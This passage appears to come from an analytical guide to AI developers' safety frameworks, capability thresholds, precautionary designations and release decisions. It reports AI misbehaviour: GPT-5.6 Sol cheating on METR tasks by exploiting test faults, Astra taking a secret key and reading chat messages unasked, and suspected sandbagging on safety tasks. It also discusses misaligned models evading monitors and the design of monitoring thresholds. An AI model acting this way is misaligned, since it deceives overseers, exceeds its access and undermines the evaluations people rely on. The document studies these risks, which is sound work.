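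This leaves a lot to judgement when a result is unclear, though the burden of proof increases with the danger. For sabotage risk, Anthropic would initially accept a simple argument that the model is not capable enough to carry it out. As that becomes harder to show, a developer would probably need some combination of restrictions on the model, monitoring and evidence about its propensities.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test proved easier than expected, but it is also an easy way to dismiss an unwelcome result. Requiring a written explanation, approved by someone outside the project, would make such misuse harder. Google has also added lower "Tracked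 Capability Levels" for some risks, which allow it to respond proportionately before a model reaches a critical level.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. Before deployment, either of them can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta compares each model with similar ones and uses the model's performance to decide when to test further, rather than running a fixed set of tests on every model.

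| Developer | When safeguards are due | What happens when the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: before deployment. Critical: during development too | OpenAI has treated models as over the threshold |
| Anthropic | Company plans for each threshold, with broader recommendations for the industry | Overall judgement, with a fuller argument needed as the risk becomes harder to exclude |
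| Google | Misuse: before external deployment. AI research: also before high-risk internal deployment | Closer assessment and a response plan, which may change the alert threshold |
| Meta | Before further development or deployment of a model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Two named officers can ask for tests, require safeguards or approve |

OpenAI's practice is the best of these for unclear results, because no one has to persuade others that caution is needed before it applies. It would be stronger as a written commitment.

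The policies also differ in how much they let rivals' models affect the decision. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. But if two developers reason this way, each can justify releasing a poorly protected model by pointing to the other's.

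### Reading a system card: Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains findings on three thresholds. For each finding, it helps to ask what evidence supports it and what a different finding would have changed.

CB-1 is the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having this ability, so its policy requires protections at least as strong as the set it calls ASL-3. These include stronger security, screening programs, paid outside testers, and exemptions for trusted users. Because Anthropic already applies these protections without proof that a beginner could build a weapon with the model's help, more evidence of the ability would not change which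 protections apply.

The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic did not treat Opus 5 as having this ability. If it had, it would have extended the protections to a wider range of uses, and it would have had to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further and would probably require security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

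Evidence about CB-2 is hard to get because so few specialists exist that a developer can hardly run a large trial with them. For CB-1, it can recruit science graduates. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to match the danger more closely, so anyone comparing the Opus 5 finding with one from before that date should check that both use the same definition.

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress made without much help from AI over at least three generations of models.

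Doubling researchers' productivity may fall well short of doubling the pace of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at twice the pace would bring two such gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 met neither condition, because it was about as good at AI research as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic used a similar comparison to judge that the risk from the model's own behaviour was very low, since Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no worrying new tendencies. Such comparisons are quick and often reasonable, but they carry over any mistake in the earlier assessment, and they don't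 work for a model that is clearly more capable than all earlier ones.

The July finding also does not remove the doubts Anthropic had in February. Those doubts concerned a lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research, which is not a separate threshold in version 3.4. It is much easier to show that a model cannot replace an entire research staff. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. Such thresholds would be especially useful here because a change in pace takes time to confirm. After a year at twice the usual pace, a developer has two years' worth of new abilities to deal with. Anthropic partly addresses this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

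A finding can also lead to different actions for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

### How many clean trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

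A developer concerned that a model might occasionally do something harmful unprompted, such as deleting a customer's files, needs to know how often it happens. A test with no failures can be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose the model fails at a true rate *p* and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates there is a simple approximation:

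*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | Highest rate not excluded | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
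|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

Small tests also miss problems that are common enough to matter. If a model fails in an average of one in 1,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will show no failures.

Developers can use the same approximation to plan a test. To find how many trials they need, they multiply the expected number of runs by three and divide by the number of failures they could tolerate. A developer that expects a million runs and could tolerate 50 failures needs about 60,000 trials without a failure. If it can run only 3,000, it should not claim that the test meets its standard.

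A single failure raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 1% to 1.6% with 300 trials. If developers fix that failure, they should not count the other 299 trials as a clean test, because the repaired model is a different model and needs its own trials.

The number of trials can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. If 300 trials consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the model nearly always behaves the same way in a given situation, they provide little more evidence than 30 trials. The situations also have to resemble real use, and the limit means little if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

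Few developers can run 3 million realistic trials of a long task. They can instead look for situations where failure is more likely. For example, if a model fails in 1% of unusually difficult situations, and these make up one in 10,000 real runs, they contribute about one failure per million runs. Testing these situations directly requires far fewer trials, but the estimate depends on finding the right situations and knowing how common they are.

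Real use supplies many more runs than testing does, but a developer can only count the failures it notices. If monitoring catches half of them, the developer needs twice as many runs with no detected failure to support the same upper limit on the failure rate. A claim that harmful behaviour is extremely rare therefore often depends on how well the developer can monitor the model.

### OpenAI's proposal to tie limits to monitoring

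In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers must be able to monitor their models before building more capable ones. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anews reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's reason, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, is that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

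OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training. To calculate it, a developer averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token, reverses the sign to get the log-perplexity, and takes the exponential. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

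Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He regards better prediction as the main source of progress in AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores he published. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.7 would correspond to a choice among about 2.

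The best argument for the measure is that developers can use it without knowing which danger to look for. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but, according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A threshold based on a particular path to harm cannot cover a path nobody has imagined, but developers can at least use a general measure to decide when to search more widely.

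Perplexity is much less suitable as a measure of danger. Mint's *Explained* lists four problems that Pachocki himself raised:

- Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement may mean a large gain in ability.

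The score leaves out gains from reasoning, which is a serious omission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to hold back GPT-5.2. It could also encourage a developer near the limit to shift effort to kinds of training that the score doesn't measure.

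The figures are also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges using little test data. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different companies are not directly comparable.

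Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, because changes within one family of models are informative even if companies cannot compare their results. This seems right. A sudden improvement in perplexity is a good reason to run more specific tests sooner, though a stable score does not justify skipping them.

The proposal also lacks several parts of a working threshold. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. His one example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

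Developers could build on existing tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can work from a model's reasoning, and studied how this changes with more training and longer reasoning. An industry standard could, for example, require an outside evaluator to plant several thousand harmful actions and set the share that the monitor must catch before any developer trains a model past the limit. Even if the monitor caught all of 3,000 planted actions, it could still miss about one in a thousand.

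## What to do while a capability question stays open

Until a developer knows whether its model has a dangerous ability, it has to act as though the model has the ability or as though it doesn't. If the developer assumes the ability is present, anyone who wants lighter safeguards has to show that it is absent; otherwise, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants stronger safeguards.

### One result, two true descriptions

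In the release example, the developer began with a 10% chance that the ability was present, and general release was the best choice only below about 2%. If the developer runs the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and it clears this one, the chance falls to 2.4%. That is still above the break-even chance, so restricted release remains the better choice, and reporting "We cannot rule the ability out" would lead readers to it. "We found no evidence of the ability" would also be true, but most readers would take it as a reason to release the model to everyone.

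A developer that ran no tests could also report "no evidence" of an ability. "Cannot rule it out" means little unless the developer gives a standard, since nobody can be certain that a model lacks an ability. A sensible standard is the break-even chance, which is how likely the model must be to have the ability before the developer's best action changes. The developer has ruled the ability out, for one decision, when it has good reason to believe that the chance is lower than that.

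The better default depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the example, restricting a harmless model loses 4 points compared with general release, while releasing a dangerous one to everyone loses 195 points compared with restricting it, so the developer should assume the ability is present unless that is very unlikely. If a dangerous model could do only 10 points of harm under general release, the break-even chance would be 44%, and it would be reasonable to wait for positive evidence of the ability before restricting the model.

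### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

Precautionary designation means treating a model as over a capability threshold because the developer cannot show that it is below. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was similar to CB-1, which Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 5, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required ASL-3 protections by default, unless it had found the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

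In one trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. That ratio was below the acceptable limit of 2.8 in Anthropic's analysis, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the people without the model had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the limit.

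Anthropic concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not need the stronger protections, although its scores on two long virology tasks were inconclusive. A score below 50% ruled the ability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%. Anthropic reached its conclusion partly because the model had helped people less in the trial (1.70-fold) and because outside experts found it similar to an earlier model. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it shows that the company still used judgement in applying a written default.

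Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for acting early. The company wanted the protections working before any model needed them, and it expected to find faults in them that it could fix only through use. The paper also notes that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. Developers that wait for certainty will therefore delay protections the longest when danger is most plausible.

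OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's High level for biology meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and the company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology problems, but it correctly answered four of ten questions that needed a difficult search of the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the High level and that several small improvements could together bring a model up to it. This is a good use of precaution, because a developer that waits for a large improvement could miss a danger that develops gradually.

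For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI used a more explicit rule. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model must pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them does not prove that it is High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

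The default changed with only a small change in some of the data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* had described the previous programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The two models did equally well on professional hacking problems, and on the consistency test the newer one scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI used 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so if it tested both models the same way, the difference was about three successes in 102 attempts. Any cut-off will separate some models that are nearly the same, but a reader who saw only "does not reach High" could not have known how close GPT-5.2-Codex was to a model that OpenAI would treat as High.

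### Astra, from August 7 to September 1, 2026

Astra was a harder test of the default because many of the safeguards it required were not yet in place. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had assessed its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

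The public record begins on August 7 with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level. Several days of internal tests had shown a significant advance in programming and cybersecurity, and expert assessments supported taking this seriously. OpenAI did not know whether Astra met either condition, but for security purposes it assumed that Astra might.

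OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including during training and testing, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

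As of August 18, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. The company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Many Astra projects were also still waiting to move to more secure systems, with OpenAI giving priority to safety and alignment work. This was sensible because stopping safety research during a pause can delay the evidence needed to end it.

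The Hugging Face breach was probably a larger cause of the two-week pause than the August 7 statement. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the breach to strengthen its training systems, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The wider monitoring and the pause on Astra work below the new security standard clearly followed from the doubt about Astra. OpenAI also acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay, though it gave no figure.

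On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had made the restart conditional on meeting the new safety and security requirements, which it could do through its own engineering work, rather than on showing that Astra fell below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating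 system, and built working attacks on both.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not fully match the written threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, but the published examples cover one operating system and browser software. OpenAI may have had further, unpublished evidence. It said it drew the finding from its whole investigation, so some judgement remained even after the question was officially closed.

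On September 1, OpenAI still had to assume that its safeguards would hold in use. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to stop the rest. OpenAI's own testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks. The company also relied on tests in which Astra stayed within its limits. It judged the remaining risk low enough for release, with the most advanced cyber work open at first only to a small group of testers and later to more people through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

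The doubt lasted 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, Astra work would have continued for that time on systems the company itself considered too weak for a model of that kind. The caution would have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew. One correct guess also doesn't show how often such caution is needed.

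### Three estimates and one conclusion

A developer can sometimes leave a capability question open because other evidence is enough for the decision. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

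GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for example by exploiting faults in the test instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
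|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this method could underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval corresponds to tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work.

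METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. A more precise time horizon would have helped compare models, but it would have changed this judgement only if it had outweighed that other evidence.

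The conclusion seems reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. The trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which is the model a developer should worry about most. Much of the remaining evidence also came from OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed METR's text under a confidentiality agreement and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

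The GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra cases differ mainly in what the other evidence suggested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it suggested an ordinary improvement, so a confusing test was not enough reason to assume the worst. For Astra, OpenAI's tests showed a significant advance, and together with expert assessments they led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer should check the other evidence before choosing a default, because an unclear result can call for caution in one case and little change in another.

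### Why a release that nobody can undo needs stronger evidence

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider a natural area that people could build on now or later. People cannot restore the land once they build on it, but if they preserve it they can still build next year. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, called option value, because it lets them act on what they learn. This value exists even for someone who cares only about the average result and does not mind risk.

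Decision-makers often replace an uncertain future with its average and plan as if that average were certain. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* shows that this makes them choose irreversible actions too often, because it leaves out the benefit of being able to respond to new information.

In the release example, suppose as before that benefits and harms build up evenly over twelve months. If the developer discovers after three months that the model is dangerous and withdraws it, the loss is 50 points instead of 200. The chance of danger at which general and restricted release are equally good then rises from about 2% (4/199) to about 8% (4/49). At the original estimate of 10%, restricted release is still better, but the comparison is now only 4.9 points to 4.

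The developer gets this benefit only if the harm builds up gradually and the developer notices it and acts in time. If the developer manages this half the time, the average loss is 125 points and the break-even chance is only about 3%. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model should therefore test how quickly it can do so.

A fair comparison should also let the developer change a restricted release. Suppose the developer will learn after three months whether the model has the ability, whichever release it chooses. It can start with a restricted release, then open the model to everyone if the ability is absent or withdraw it if the ability is present. This gives 9 points in the harmless case and −1.25 in the dangerous one. The next table shows how likely the ability can be before immediate general release stops being the better choice.

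| Type of general release | Compared with restricting for the whole year | Compared with restricting for three months, then deciding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw it after three months | about 8% | about 2% |
| Nobody can withdraw it | about 2% | about 0.5% |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a release that nobody can withdraw. At a 1% chance that the ability is present, the best option is to restrict the model for three months and then decide, which is worth 8.9 points. Publishing at once is worth 7.9 and restricting the model for the whole year is worth 5.9, so someone who compared only those two would publish.

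Open weights also make the capability question harder to answer, because other people can keep a copy for years, train it further and remove its refusals. The developer has to test the model as published and also estimate what it could do after a skilled outsider has modified it.

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone an open-weight model planned for the following week. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, didn't know how long this would take, and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released two open-weight models on August 5. By then it had trained a version of the larger one for dangerous biology and cyber tasks and judged that this version remained below the High capability level.

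During that delay, on July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it could not show to be below the High level for biology. While that question was open, the company was willing to release a model that ran on its own computers with safeguards, but it delayed one that it could not recall after release. The two models differed in other ways, so this does not prove that reversibility determined OpenAI's decisions, but the decisions are consistent with option-value reasoning.

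Waiting for more evidence is useful only if the developer expects to learn something that could change its choice. A three-month delay with no tests planned only loses three months of benefit. Holding a model back can also cause irreversible losses, for example if criminals exploit a flaw that defenders could have found with the model's help. The developer should weigh these losses too, and they are a reason to give defenders early access instead of withholding the model from everyone.

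### The case against precautionary defaults

The most direct objection to a precautionary default is that it takes useful tools away from people who mean no harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks unrelated to security. After releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rerouted requests that its monitors flagged as high-risk to an older model with weaker cyber skills, according to its *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of use, but a security researcher could still lose access to the newer model when it would help most.

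A good precautionary rule will also look wasteful most of the time. Suppose a developer restricts 20 models, each with a 3% chance of having the dangerous ability in the release example. On average, the developer gives up about 78 points of benefit from harmless models and avoids 117 points of loss from dangerous ones, so the rule is worthwhile. But there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 models is dangerous. More than half of the developers who follow this rule would therefore give up benefits without avoiding any loss, and their managers would have an understandable reason to drop it.

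The best response to an open capability question is to make the safeguards narrow, which reduces the burden of precaution without requiring the developer to prove first that the danger is absent. ASL-3, for example, targets long, complex help with weapons, and its first screening programs covered only biological weapons. Narrowing works less well for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help.

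Another objection is that one company's caution may help a less careful rival. Axios quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against extra monitoring or a few weeks of restricted work, which are what a precautionary designation usually requires. The argument also suits any company that wants to continue, so a developer that uses it should name the rival model and explain what harm the delay would cause.

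People can also confuse a precautionary label with a finding that a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but Altman described it as the first model that "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of release. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company did not reach that finding until two weeks later. One person discussing *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model reaching ASL-3 differed from a model being treated as if it had.

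The label may also become routine. OpenAI used almost the same wording about biology for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and it later gave GPT-5.5 Instant the High label for both biology and cybersecurity, the first of its Instant models to receive it. These labels may all have been correct, since newer models are generally more capable. But once most new models have the same label, it no longer helps identify which ones need closer attention.

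*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for taking the precaution of classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and considered this approach essential. Developers can fix the problem with labels fairly easily by publishing whether they have found the ability or only failed to rule it out, which result would remove the label, and when they will next test for it. Anthropic did part of this in 2025 when it wrote that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. It gave no date, and more than a year later it was treating Claude Opus 5 as over the corresponding threshold. That was probably sensible for a more capable model, but it shows how a provisional measure can become permanent even if the original question is never clearly answered.

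A label is also of little use if people disagree about what it requires. OpenAI chose the cautious label for GPT-5.3-Codex, treating it as a model with High cyber ability. After the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had not put in place the protections against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

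The hardest objection to answer is that developers choose their own default. A company can call a model High when the necessary safeguards are already available and find "no evidence" when they would be expensive. Astra is some evidence against this, since OpenAI accepted delays and paused work before it had proof. But the breach had already given OpenAI strong reasons to improve security, so the case doesn't show what it would have done without the breach.

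Writing the default down in advance would help, because a company that departed from it would have to explain why. But the company could also rewrite the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework while the question about Astra was still open. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise rules that mostly dated from 2023. A developer in that position should still decide the open case under the old rules, unless the new ones are stricter, and ask someone outside the company to confirm that it did.

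## How to weigh doubts about a model's intentions and behaviour

A developer that knows its model could do serious harm still has to judge whether it would. Tests settle this question of propensity less easily than a question of capability, because even a thousand good results do not show what the model would do in a situation nobody tested. The doubt matters most when the model has the ability and access to do serious harm and other safeguards would probably not stop it.

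A model is misaligned if it tends to act against its developer's intentions. The cause does not have to resemble a human motive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the misbehaviour the company sees in programming work to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

### When the doubt should change a decision

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, meaning it would try to do serious harm given the opportunity. Multiplying that 5% by two other rough probabilities shows where the doubt matters.

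| Use of the model | It has the ability and access | Safeguards miss the attempt | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising public documents, without tools | 1% | 50% | 0.025% |
| Writing code on isolated computers, with careful review | 50% | 5% | 0.125% |
| Running the company's training systems, with little review | 90% | 50% | 2.25% |

Research that cut the 5% to 0.5% would lower the last figure by about two percentage points. It would lower the first by about 0.02 percentage points, which hardly justifies a delay.

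Ability can also matter more than inclination when a developer compares two models. If one model attempts a forbidden attack four times as often as another, but each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed, the better-behaved model still does 2.5 times as much harm. Astra's behaviour therefore deserves more scrutiny than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested both models against a well-defended simulated network. With its safeguards off, Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

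One weakness of the rule is that a model can do harm without tools if people act on its advice. A model that checks the safety of its successor could do harm by overlooking a fault, so "access" has to include influence over important decisions. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging") on some safety tasks.

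The other weakness is that the chances in the table are not independent. A misaligned model might hide its ability during tests and also conceal its attempts from monitors. If careful review misses 5% of careless mistakes but 50% of deliberate sabotage, the chance of harm in the second row is 1.25%, ten times the figure shown. A developer should therefore estimate how well its safeguards work against a model that is trying to evade them.

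### Three claims that need different evidence

When a developer reports that its model behaves well, it could mean any of these:

- The model did not misbehave in the tests.
- It would not misbehave in ordinary use.
- It would not misbehave when the stakes were high and it believed that nobody was watching.

Anyone with the test records can check whether the model misbehaved in the tests, but checking how it behaves in ordinary use requires a sample of realistic work. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had already given to Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

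Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read chat messages without asking. The difference in flags is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work, though OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from customers' tasks.

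The simulation is much weaker evidence about high-stakes situations. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would mean the misbehaviour was part of a broader plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have recognised a plan. Few ordinary programming tasks offer a model an opportunity for misbehaviour worth hiding, so finding no plans in them is unsurprising.

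No test can directly measure what a model does when it is unobserved and the stakes are real, because the testers are watching and would not risk a real disaster. They can only build a situation that looks real and hope the model treats it as real.

### What a clean test is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 are seriously misaligned and the other 950 are sound and always pass the test. If misaligned models pass nine times in ten, 45 of the 995 models that pass are misaligned, or 4.5%, which is barely below the original 5%. If they pass only one time in ten, 5 of the 955 models that pass are misaligned, or 0.5%.

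Let *p* stand for the chance of misalignment before the test and *q* for the chance that a misaligned model passes. Then:

P(misaligned | pass) = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

When *p* is small, passing the test multiplies it by roughly *q*, so people who disagree about *p* can still agree on the factor by which a pass should reduce it. For the last use in the earlier table, running the company's training systems, passing the weaker test lowers the chance of serious harm from 2.25% to about 2%, and passing the stronger one lowers it to about 0.24%. A developer that accepts at most a 1% chance of serious harm could allow this use only if the model passed the stronger test.

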